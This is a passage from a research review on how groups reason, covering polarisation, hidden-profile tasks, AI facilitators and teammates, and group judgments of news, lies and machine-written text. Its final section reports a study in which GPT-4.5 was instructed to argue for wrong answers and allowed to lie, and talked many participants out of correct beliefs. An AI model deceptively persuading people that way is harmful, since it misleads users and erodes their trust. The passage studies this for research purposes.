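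Groups had already struggled with the factual, non-political syllogisms when an invalid argument led to a believable conclusion. In six of the eight cases where a lone correct member failed to persuade the group, the group faced such an argument.

### Group polarisation

Researchers usually can't score answers to political questions as right or wrong, so they measure how far opinions move. They often find group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought this pattern regular enough to call it a law in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Psychologists have proposed two main causes.

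One explanation is that members know more arguments for one side than for the other. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a proposal that the others don't, and all three know the same single argument against it. After they have told each other everything, each knows six arguments for the proposal and one against, and all three are surer than before. Hogg and Tindale trace this explanation to Vinokur and Burnstein, who assumed that arguments known to only one member account for most of the persuasion. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption, because groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knows.

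The other proposed cause is social comparison. When people can't check an opinion against the facts, they check it against other people's opinions. Someone who thinks of herself as a keen environmentalist may find that everyone else is just as keen, and take a stronger position to stay keener than most. Someone who held back for fear of seeming extreme may find that there was no need. If this account is right, hearing where the others stand should be enough to shift people's opinions, whereas the first account requires them to hear new reasons.

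A group's decision can become more extreme without either process. Suppose five people rate a proposal 8, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10. The average is 6.6, but a group that adopts its middle rating will settle on 8. It then looks more enthusiastic than its members were on average, but only because it ignored the one opponent. Polarisation is not always a mistake. If the six arguments in the earlier example are good ones, the three people are right to be surer. The danger is that they can't tell how many arguments against the proposal they would have heard in a different group.

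### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in like-minded groups. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked with each other, and residents of mostly conservative Colorado Springs did the same. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

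In a later article on the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade and colleagues report that opinions within the groups also became more alike, and that both changes appeared even when people stated their views anonymously. This suggests that people weren't just pretending to agree. But it doesn't show which of the two causes was at work, since comparing oneself with others can change private opinions as well as public ones.

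The Colorado groups became both more alike and more extreme, but one can happen without the other. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call a fall in the variance of opinions "homogenization" and a move of the average towards the nearer extreme "polarization". If three people at 2, 4 and 9 on a ten-point scale all move to 5, they have homogenised without polarising, because their average was already 5.

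The political scientist James Fishkin, one of Luskin's co-authors, organises discussions differently, bringing together people with opposing views, giving them balanced briefing materials and using moderators. Even Sunstein (2000) accepts that these groups do not systematically polarise, which he attributes to participants receiving competing claims on each issue. Colorado Politics (2026) reports a case from Fishkin's book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* in which Republican participants' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about unpaid taxes and crime, but learnt that such immigrants pay considerable taxes and have low crime rates.

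The Colorado results suggest that those Republicans' support would have risen above 79% if they had talked only to each other. But we can't tell what caused the shift from one large change chosen as an example. The facts in the briefing might have caused most of it without any discussion. Or some Republicans might have conformed to the rest of the room because they were outnumbered on that question, in a direction that Fishkin's readers may happen to welcome. Fishkin's discussions also differ from the Colorado ones in membership, materials and moderation. To find out which of these differences prevents polarisation, someone would have to change them one at a time, for example by giving like-minded groups the balanced materials.

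### False memories

People who recall an event together can pass on mistakes too. A person who is unsure what happened may accept a partner's version instead of offering their own, and if the partner is wrong, both report the same false detail. Anyone who hears them afterwards hears what sound like two independent memories. But partners can also catch each other's mistakes. *Positive and negative effects of collaboration on suggestibility and false memory* (Rossi-Arnaud, Spataro and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on group recall, most of which found fewer false memories in groups.

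Their own experiment divided 60 Italian students into 20 groups of three. Ten groups worked together by video call, while the other ten were simulated groups whose members worked alone. One task used lists of related words, such as "candy", "sugar" and "honey", which can lead people to remember "sweet" although it was not on the list. The real groups falsely recalled fewer such words than the simulated groups, but they also recalled fewer of the words that were on the lists.

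That comparison makes real groups look better at avoiding errors than they are. In this kind of research, a simulated group is usually credited with everything that any of its members recalled, including mistakes. If each person has a 40% chance of falsely remembering "sweet", at least one of three will do so 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A real group that reported the word 50% of the time would do worse than its average member but still look much better than the simulated group. A simple majority vote among the three would include the word only 35% of the time.

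The students also heard a story about a robbery and answered 20 questions about it a day later. Fifteen were misleading, such as one that asked whether the woman's name was Anna Balducci when it was Anna Colucci. The real groups gave in to fewer of these misleading questions. An earlier experiment by Rossi-Arnaud's team helps explain why. When the researchers also counted the times a member had accepted a false detail and the others had then corrected it, the groups' advantage disappeared. The members had been as easy to mislead as people working alone, but someone else in the group often noticed the mistake.

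Groups kept some advantage even after an experimenter told participants that they had made errors and must answer again, so correction isn't the whole explanation. Being in a group may also make people more cautious about what they claim to remember, which would explain why they reported fewer true words as well as fewer false ones. Correction requires a member who remembers the detail differently and speaks up. If two witnesses both misheard the name as Balducci, discussing it would only make them more certain of it.

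## When the decisive fact is known to one member and never discussed

A group can choose badly even when no member has made a mistake, because the facts that would change the decision are scattered among them. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which members can identify the best option only by sharing facts that no one else in the group knows.

Suppose Eva, Omar and Ruth have to choose between two offices, and every advantage in this table matters equally:

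| Who knows it | Advantages of the north office | Advantages of the south office |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Larger | Cheaper, brighter, near the station, has parking |
| Only Eva | Quiet, prompt repairs | |
| Only Omar | Fast internet, flexible lease | |
| Only Ruth | Good heating, no building work planned | |

Each of the three members knows three advantages of the north office and four of the south office, so all three arrive preferring the south. Together they know seven advantages of the north office and still only four of the south. If they voted before talking, they would unanimously choose the wrong office. Only discussion could correct this, so the group ought to gain a great deal from it.

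### Why the private facts stay private

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used the same numbers to explain why they expected groups to fail. People rarely mention everything they know, and a fact has more chances to come up if more members know it. If *k* members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability *m*, the chance that it comes up is

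1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If *m* is 0.3, a fact that only Eva knows has a 30% chance of coming up, and a fact that all three know has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). On average, the discussion will cover 2.6 advantages of the south office and 2.5 of the north, although the north has nearly twice as many.

Eva needs to hear only two new advantages of the north office to put it ahead, by five to four. Omar and Ruth know four that she doesn't, and the chance that they mention at least two is 35%. In a larger group, the shared facts would take up even more of the discussion. With six members, a fact known to all has an 88% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one still has a 30% chance. This fits the research that *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises, in which larger groups talked for longer and covered more of the shared facts, but not necessarily more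 of the private ones.

So far, the members' preferences have not affected which facts they mention. But all three prefer the south office, and Stasser and Titus expected people to mention mainly facts that support the option they already favour. Such facts come to mind more easily, and group members expect each other to argue for their own choice. If this halves the chance that Omar and Ruth mention a private fact about the north office, to 15%, the chance that Eva hears two such facts drops from 35% to 11%.

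Even when somebody mentions a private fact, it carries less weight than a shared one. When Omar says that the south office is near the station, the other two can confirm it. When he says that the north office has fast internet, nobody can confirm it, and they may wonder whether he misheard. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) calls this confirmation "social validation". People also reward each other for agreeing. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants thought a partner more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported the participants' own preference. Partners who got this positive feedback then brought up more such facts.

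Groups might still decide badly even if their members shared everything they knew, because people also judge facts more favourably when those facts fit their initial preference. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated in 2010 that, even with complete sharing, almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone.

### What groups choose when their facts are scattered

Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities and four unattractive ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each member read about only two of A's attractive qualities but all four of the unattractive ones, though the group together had every fact.

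Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 partly informed groups. All seven partly informed groups that chose A included at least two members who had favoured A from the start. Of all 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had begun with at least as many supporters as any other. The members were thus following much the same majority rule that spreads common errors, even though they had the facts to overturn the majority's choice.

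Before and after the discussion, participants also wrote down what they remembered. Members of the partly informed groups became better at recalling the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. If the groups had pooled their knowledge, members should instead have learnt many new drawbacks of that candidate.

Stasser and Titus treat choosing the "best" candidate as a matter of judgment, since nobody can prove that eight good qualities outweigh another candidate's four, and only 67% of the fully informed students preferred A before they talked. But the comparison doesn't depend on A being the correct choice, because groups with the same facts available to them chose very differently depending on who had read what.

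Clearer incentives do not remove the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave every fact an explicit rating and paid people for finding the best candidate, yet groups chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers also considered whether people could remember enough of the facts to share them.

The main meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), combined 65 studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to make the best choice than groups whose members all had every fact. This is probably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of percentages would mean that hidden-profile groups succeed at most 12.5% of the time, and they often do better. Dividing the odds by eight would lower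 a success rate of 80% to 33%.

Lu and colleagues also related groups' decisions to what they had discussed. According to Nicholson and colleagues, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with the share of private facts that came up, which is strong for this kind of research, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on private facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed. But nobody assigned groups to discuss more or less private information. A group with a stubborn dissenter, or one that takes the task seriously, might both share more facts and weigh them better, so we can't infer from the correlations how much a group would gain if someone merely got it to share more.

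### Disagreement before the discussion

Eva, Omar and Ruth have little reason to share what they know, because they agree from the start. Stasser and Titus suspected that disagreement would help, so in some groups they distributed the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. These groups chose A no more often than the rest (12% against 24%, a difference that could be due to chance). But the facts only loosely determined people's preferences, so many groups didn't have the intended disagreement.

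Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, corrected this by asking people for their preferences before forming the groups. Three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven advantages and three disadvantages, and the others each had four advantages and six disadvantages, but the information given to each student made the best pilot look slightly worse than the rest. The fourth pilot mattered because, with only three options, a three-person group in which everyone disagreed would have to include someone who favoured the best one, and researchers could not tell whether the disagreement or that person had helped.

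| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Members had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members named their favourite, found that they all had the same one and chose it.

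The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is fairly weak (p = 0.044), and these groups chose the best pilot about as often as random picking would have (25%). Disagreement may mostly have kept them from settling on the wrong pilot at once. Having someone who favoured the best pilot made a much bigger difference. That person had read no better facts than anyone else and had just weighed them differently, so they usually hadn't worked out the answer. But by defending their opinion, they gave the other members a reason to discuss the best pilot and a chance to add advantages that only those members knew.

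If disagreement helps, a group might try to create it deliberately. Greitemeyer and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate, which brought out more private facts but did not improve decisions. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment in which devil's advocates improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

A simpler remedy is to keep preferences out of the conversation at first. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they knew nothing of the other members' preferences, but 28% did when they had been told what the others supposedly preferred. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. This is compatible with the finding that pairs make better numerical estimates if each partner first writes one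 down alone, because members can form a view in private and still go through the facts before anyone announces a choice.

### An AI facilitator that asks for facts

A facilitator could make sure that everyone contributes, and a language model can do this cheaply. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes in an online chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event like the Olympics. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2, but each member saw only some of the facts, and on those Myloria was ahead.

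A quarter of the groups had no help, and another quarter saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator without access to any of the facts, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or an extra participant with no special training. The facilitator's job was to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and often called on quiet members by name.

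| Help | Groups in which every member shared a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron | Would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Their decisions were no better, and the differences between the four success rates could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of more than 20 percentage points in the success rate to a gain of about 6, so it is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

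Adding up what members had said would have favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of those without help (last column), so the extra facts seldom changed which city was ahead. In both conditions, far fewer groups than that chose Eldoron. A point in Myloria's score affected the choice between the two cities almost twice as much as a point in Eldoron's. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members may have given more weight to facts about the city they had preferred at first. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because participants could look at their own facts throughout the chat.

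### An AI member that knows some or all of the facts

Zercher and colleagues had 81 teams of German-speaking students work on a version of the pilot task in a laboratory. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's facts. The experimenters didn't tell participants how many of the facts Alex had.

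| Team | Private facts mentioned | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 79% | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and an AI with some of the facts | 58% | 8 of 28 (29%) |

The teams whose AI had only some of the facts discussed far more private information than the teams without an AI, yet they did no better. All eight that succeeded included someone who had favoured the best pilot beforehand, so first preferences still seem to have decided the outcome. The teams with the partly informed AI, Alex, also trusted it less and questioned its answers more often. Zercher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social validation, because no one else on the team could confirm the facts that only Alex had. But Alex was also recommending a wrong pilot, as anyone with the same facts probably would have. More than half the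 teams rightly rejected that advice, but most of them then chose another wrong pilot.

The AI with all the facts did help, though it is hard to say how. Alex could recommend the best pilot as well as list the facts, and the experimenters had told it to count advantages against disadvantages, giving each equal weight. A team could therefore choose the best pilot by following Alex's recommendation, without pooling any facts. Hearing the facts may have helped too, since 18 of the 22 teams that got Alex to list everything it knew chose the best pilot, compared with one of the other six. But the teams decided what to ask, and those that asked for everything may have been more careful anyway.

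In a real organisation, somebody would have to collect the facts from the members before an AI could have them all, and groups tend to fail at that step. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that an AI could message members individually, so it might gather their private facts before the meeting. However, an AI that chooses which facts to pass on could also steer the group. Researchers could test whether the facts or the recommendation made the difference by giving some groups only the complete list of facts and others the list and a recommendation.

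## Groups judging whether news and statements are true

A group reading a headline may not know enough to tell whether it is true, whereas the members of a group given a hidden profile together know enough to find the best option. The headline is either true or false, but members often can't prove which, the way a solver can prove the answer to the selection task. Two of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability tend not to be met, because the group lacks the information and members may not recognise the right verdict when someone proposes it.

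Group members can settle some claims much more easily than others from what they already know. One of the 32 statements that Burdea and Woon (2025) gave to groups of five in *Getting it right* was that Rome hosted the first Summer Olympics in 1896. Someone who remembers that it was Athens can say so, and the others may well recognise the name. Every group that discussed this statement got it right. Another statement was that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated it true, but few students are likely to know the polls, and every group that discussed it got it wrong.

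A group that can't prove an answer could just vote. A majority of three is right 78% of the time if each member independently has a 70% chance of being right, but only 35% if each has a 40% chance. Discussion is worth the time only if it gives more accurate answers than voting.

### Social media posts

Researchers at Stanford University compared group discussion with individual judgment and with voting in an experiment published in 2024. They collected 40 posts about health, civics and science, half of them true and half false according to fact-checkers. Each student judged ten posts. There were 124 students who worked alone, and 40 groups of three who discussed each post until they agreed on a verdict. The researchers also formed simulated groups from the students who had worked alone.

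| | False posts judged correctly | True posts judged correctly | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 82.1% | 69.8% | 76.0% |
| Groups that talked | 89.5% | 71.0% | 80.3% |
| Simulated groups, majority vote | 90.1% | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| Simulated groups, all three must be right | 57.1% | 34.4% | 45.7% |

Groups spotted more false posts than individuals without rejecting more true ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They were also less inclined to share the false posts. But three students who voted without ever meeting would have spotted as many false posts, and probably more of the true ones. The overall gap between talking and voting could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of talking, compared with a vote, between a loss of about eight percentage points and a gain of about one, so talking added little or nothing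 and may have made judgments worse.

The researchers saw more promise in the last row of the table, because the real groups also had to be unanimous and did far better than the simulated groups that needed three correct answers. But this is a very weak standard, because it counts a simulated group as wrong whenever one member errs, while a real group with one dissenter could keep talking until it agreed. Accepting a verdict only when three strangers happen to give the same one is also not a realistic alternative to discussing a post.

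### Better judgment or more suspicion

A group can get better at spotting fake news just by doubting everything. This is a serious possibility in *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), which found gains on fake news only. In the study, 111 Italian students read four news stories and rated each from 1 (most likely false) to 6 (most likely true). They then reconsidered each story and rated it again. They discussed two of the stories, one fake and one real, for six minutes each in three-person video calls, and wrote down their reasoning alone for the other two.

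Accuracy on the fake stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, on a scale where 6 is best. After solitary writing it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains was barely significant (p = 0.047). Accuracy on the real stories did not improve.

To measure accuracy, Carbone and colleagues reversed the scale for fake stories, so that a high score was always good. Reversing it back shows how believable the students found each kind of story:

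| Average rating (6 = most likely true) | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real stories | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| Fake stories | 3.14 | 2.78 |
| Gap between them | 0.16 | 0.37 |

At first the students could barely tell real news from false. The gap between their belief in real and false stories then widened, as it would if their judgment had improved, but this change could be due to chance (p = 0.102). The evidence that they believed the stories less overall was much stronger (p < 0.001). These figures combine the stories that students discussed with those they wrote about, so they can't show whether discussion in particular made students warier of real news.

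Carbone and colleagues explain the lack of improvement on real news by saying that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while only facts can prove it true. That seems right, but it also means discussion could make people doubt true stories.

They put more weight on who moved towards whom. Of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate about the fake story on average, 30 improved after the discussion and four got worse. Of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate, 16 got worse and 11 improved. If people had only conformed, the two groups should have moved towards their partners equally often. But becoming more suspicious of a fake story also makes a student more accurate about it, so a discussion that made everyone warier would produce the same pattern. It would also explain why 15 of the 22 students who were exactly as accurate as their partners improved. The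 same analysis of the real stories would help to show whether arguments or wariness caused the improvement, because suspicion makes people less accurate about real stories and an argument for the truth has to overcome it.

Carbone and colleagues also found a possible transfer effect. Students who had their group discussions first later improved on the fake story they considered alone, from 3.72 to 4.17. Those who worked alone first did not (4.04 to 4.00). Perhaps the students who began with discussion learnt from each other how to question a story, but they had also started lower, by chance, and so had more room to improve. Transfer is also harder to interpret here than on the Linda puzzle, where the new problem had the same logical structure. One fake story claimed that Covid vaccines contained formaldehyde, which it linked to tumours, and the other that mammograms increased the risk of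 thyroid cancer. Knowing what is wrong with the first doesn't reveal what is wrong with the second, though a habit of asking for evidence or a general distrust of health scares might carry over.

The study used only two fake stories, both about health, so it can't support conclusions about fake news in general. The real stories are also problematic. One reported that a Canadian company was selling a version of Nutella with marijuana in it. The other, an Italian newspaper article, said that reusing a surgical mask does more harm than not wearing one. The study counted this article as real, so a student who doubted it during the pandemic lost points for what may have been good judgment.

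### Lies

Discussion has done better against voting when people judge whether a speaker is lying. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes four experiments on this that Klein and Epley published in 2015. In the first two, individuals or groups of three watched ten videos of people making statements. The third used *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants could win large sums by judging when others were lying.

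According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, groups detected lies better than individuals every time. Klein and Epley concluded that the advantage came from discussion, not from adding up separate opinions. Voting could hardly have helped much, because people usually do only slightly better than a coin toss at detecting lies. If three independent judges are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right 53% of the time. Discussion may have helped because one member had noticed a detail that the others had missed.

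Groups' advantage in spotting lies doesn't seem to come from mere suspicion. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, note that Klein and Epley's groups recognised truthful statements as well as individuals did, and they cite a 2004 study with the same pattern. But one experiment found no advantage for pairs, and another found none for groups of three to six. The second experiment used only two speakers, so its result may be specific to them.

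In their fourth experiment, Klein and Epley varied whether people judged the videos alone before or after discussing them. Carbone and colleagues report that opinions formed in advance limited the benefit of discussion. By contrast, pairs making numerical estimates did better if each partner had first written down a number. Carbone and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict commits people to a definite position, and that people overrate their ability to detect lies.

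Hamlin and colleagues tested whether reading other people's reasons works as well as talking. In their online study, 250 people judged whether 16 written accounts of holidays were true; half were invented. After each verdict, 200 of the participants read the verdicts and reasons of one, five, nine or 13 earlier participants and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9% when they read 13 people's responses, but by only one percentage point when they read one person's. A control group that reread a summary of each account became slightly less accurate.

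These gains are small given that about 70% of the verdicts participants read were correct. Those who read 13 verdicts ended up slightly less accurate than the verdicts themselves. They would probably have done much better by ignoring the reasons and adopting the majority verdict. A majority of 13 independent verdicts is right about 94% of the time if each has a 70% chance of being right, and 77% of the time if each has a 60% chance. Participants were no more likely to change their minds when more of the verdicts contradicted them. Hamlin and colleagues are probably right to take this as a sign that people were not just following the majority.

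### Text written by a machine

In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 49 freelancers read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify the one paragraph in each that a language model had written. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They first worked alone, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three, and then each person answered again.

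Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8%. In half of the groups, a chatbot also asked questions to keep the discussion going, some of them based on questions people had asked in the DeliData conversations. Accuracy in those groups rose from 48.9% to 57.4%, a nearly identical gain. The groups with the chatbot considered more options and reached agreement more often (95% against 85%), but their final answers were not reliably better, so agreement is a poor measure of whether a facilitator has helped.

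Lee and colleagues did not compare group discussion with voting, but the effect of a vote can be roughly estimated. If wrong answers split evenly between the two human-written paragraphs and ties were settled at random, three people who are each right 45.8% of the time would get about 50% by voting, while a pair would gain nothing. Discussion may therefore have added a few percentage points. But everyone saw the articles twice, and no one repeated the task alone, so part of the gain may have come from a second look. The machine paragraphs also came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Current models' writing may no longer contain oddities that one person could point out to another.

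### After a retraction

Sometimes everyone in a group has read the correct account but has trouble remembering it. People who learn that a report was wrong often keep relying on it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Chen, Zhong and Li (2024), in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, gave 48 students pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article blamed a wildfire on arson, and in some versions the second reported that lightning had caused it. Students then recalled the stories, either alone or in discussion with two others, before answering questions alone.

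People who had talked scored 0.92 for remembering the correction, against 0.73 for those who had worked alone. They also relied less on the retracted cause when they reasoned about the event (0.57 against 0.71). When there was no correction, talking made no reliable difference. This suggests that people reminded each other of the correction rather than just becoming more doubtful of everything they had read.

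A correction that everyone has read is also easy to demonstrate. If someone says "it was lightning", the others can often recognise it even if they had forgotten. If we treat 0.73 as the chance that one person remembers, at least one of three will remember 98% of the time. But the experiment compared groups with people recalling alone, so we can't say how a vote would have done. A second experiment compared free discussion, taking turns and recalling alone, with either six or 12 minutes for recall. It adds little because its tables contradict its text, apparently because the labels of two conditions were swapped.

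### Chat against a real vote

Most of these comparisons with voting rely on simulation or arithmetic, but Burdea and Woon had real groups vote, some in silence and some after up to three minutes of text chat. The 250 participants, students in Pittsburgh, judged factual statements about politics and history, as well as claims by politicians such as Nancy Pelosi and Marco Rubio. They first privately estimated how likely each statement was to be true. Groups of five then decided by majority vote, and every member earned a dollar if the group was right.

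Across all statements, silent groups were right 53% of the time and groups that chatted were right 60% of the time. But the effect of chatting depended on how many people had leaned toward the correct answer beforehand. Burdea and Woon call a statement easy if more than 60% of people leaned that way, and hard if fewer than 40% did.

| Statements | Individual votes without chat | Group decisions without chat | Individual votes after chat | Group decisions after chat |
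|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, chat made individual votes slightly more accurate but group decisions less accurate. Burdea and Woon suggest that members may have raised unnecessary doubts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the slight improvement in individual votes.

A simpler explanation is that members stopped voting independently. Without chat, only 15% to 20% of votes were unanimous, so a few mistaken members on an easy statement were usually outvoted. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time will have a correct majority 92% of the time, which matches the result for groups without chat. After chat, 65% to 70% of votes were unanimous. If all five members always voted alike, the group would be right as often as a single member, and the last two columns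 of the table are almost identical.

The same loss of independence helps on hard statements, where a majority vote without discussion makes a common mistake even more common. If members had learnt nothing from the chat but had all voted the same way, group accuracy would still have risen from 22% to about 33%. Only the rest of the rise, to 44%, must come from better individual judgment. Group accuracy alone therefore overstates how much people learnt about hard statements and understates how much they learnt about easy ones.

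The conversations varied widely. In one, four members only said they thought a statement about immigration was true, and it was false. Groups exchanged more facts and arguments about the harder statements, but the share of such messages did not predict whether a group got the answer right. Groups were about 27 percentage points more likely to be right if their most confident member had leaned toward the right answer beforehand, and the difference was about the same for their most talkative member. The number of members who had leaned toward the right answer mattered much less. When people can't check each other's facts, confidence and talkativeness seem to strongly influence a group's answer, as in the geography game.

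### When talking is better than voting

The results follow a fairly consistent pattern when ordered by individual accuracy. In the row for machine-written text, the vote is the rough calculation given earlier, and the groups are those without a chatbot.

| Task | Individuals | Silent vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard statements | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Machine-written paragraphs | 46% | about 50% | 55% |
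| Medium statements | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| True posts | 70% | 77% | 71% |
| Easy statements | 77% | 92% | 83% |
| False posts | 82% | 90% | 90% |

Discussion did better than a vote where individuals were right about half the time or less. Klein and Epley's results on lies fit this pattern, since people who judge lies alone do little better than chance. Discussion did as well as a vote on the false posts, but worse on the easy statements and probably on the true posts. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. Still, Burdea and Woon found within a single experiment that discussion did better than a vote on hard statements and worse on easy ones, although they sorted the statements by difficulty only after collecting the data.

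The pattern arises partly because a vote does badly when most people are wrong, so groups that discuss can beat it without being very accurate. On the hard statements, groups that chatted were right twice as often as silent groups, but still less than half the time.

A group facing a new rumour also doesn't know which row it is in. Burdea and Woon note that their measure of difficulty requires knowing the truth in advance, and suggest asking experts or a pilot group how hard a question seems. That may not work for misleading claims, since a claim that fools most people may seem easy to judge. A group could record private verdicts before talking and decide later whether to rely on them, but Klein and Epley's results suggest that committing to a verdict first may reduce what people gain from discussion.

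## Whether listeners still favour the truth when an AI argues

A member who has solved the selection task can win over the others partly because the wrong answer is hard to defend. Nobody can give a good reason for turning the 4, for example. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people who defend a false position are more likely to contradict themselves or use faulty reasoning that a listener can detect. If that's right, persuaders should succeed more often when they argue for a true claim than for a false one. The size of this difference is called the truth advantage.

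A skilled AI persuader might weaken listeners' tendency to favour the truth. Researchers have mostly tested this with one listener at a time. Those tests show how many members of a group would still have the right answer when they started talking, but not what the group would do with a false argument.

### Thirty questions and an adviser that may be wrong

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two options each: 15 on physics, six on probability, five on general facts and four on logic. One was a version of the selection task. Another asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. The level goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. In a pilot study, only 19% of answers to this question were right, and someone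 could easily argue for "up" by pointing out that the rock now takes up room in the water.

Participants answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

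| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Confidence before the last conversation | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, so the adviser argued for the wrong answer on it. Even after giving four wrong answers in a row, the adviser talked 48% of people out of a right answer they had been very sure of.

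People switched to false answers at even higher rates in the first experiment, but those rates are weaker evidence than the third experiment's 48% that an AI can overturn something people think they know. In the last conversation, 96% of people who had been right switched to the wrong answer when the AI had always been right before (23 of 24), and 71% did when its record was mixed (15 of 21). But these people had been close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, compared with only about 3% in the third experiment.

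### Confidence and the truth advantage

To measure the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue about whether it was right this time. AI persuaders succeeded in 81% of these conversations when they argued for the true answer and 71% when they argued for the false one. Nearly all of the difference came from the first conversations (82% against 60%), which were about questions people felt sure of. In the last conversations, many of which were about questions people were unsure of, the rates were nearly equal (81% against 78%).

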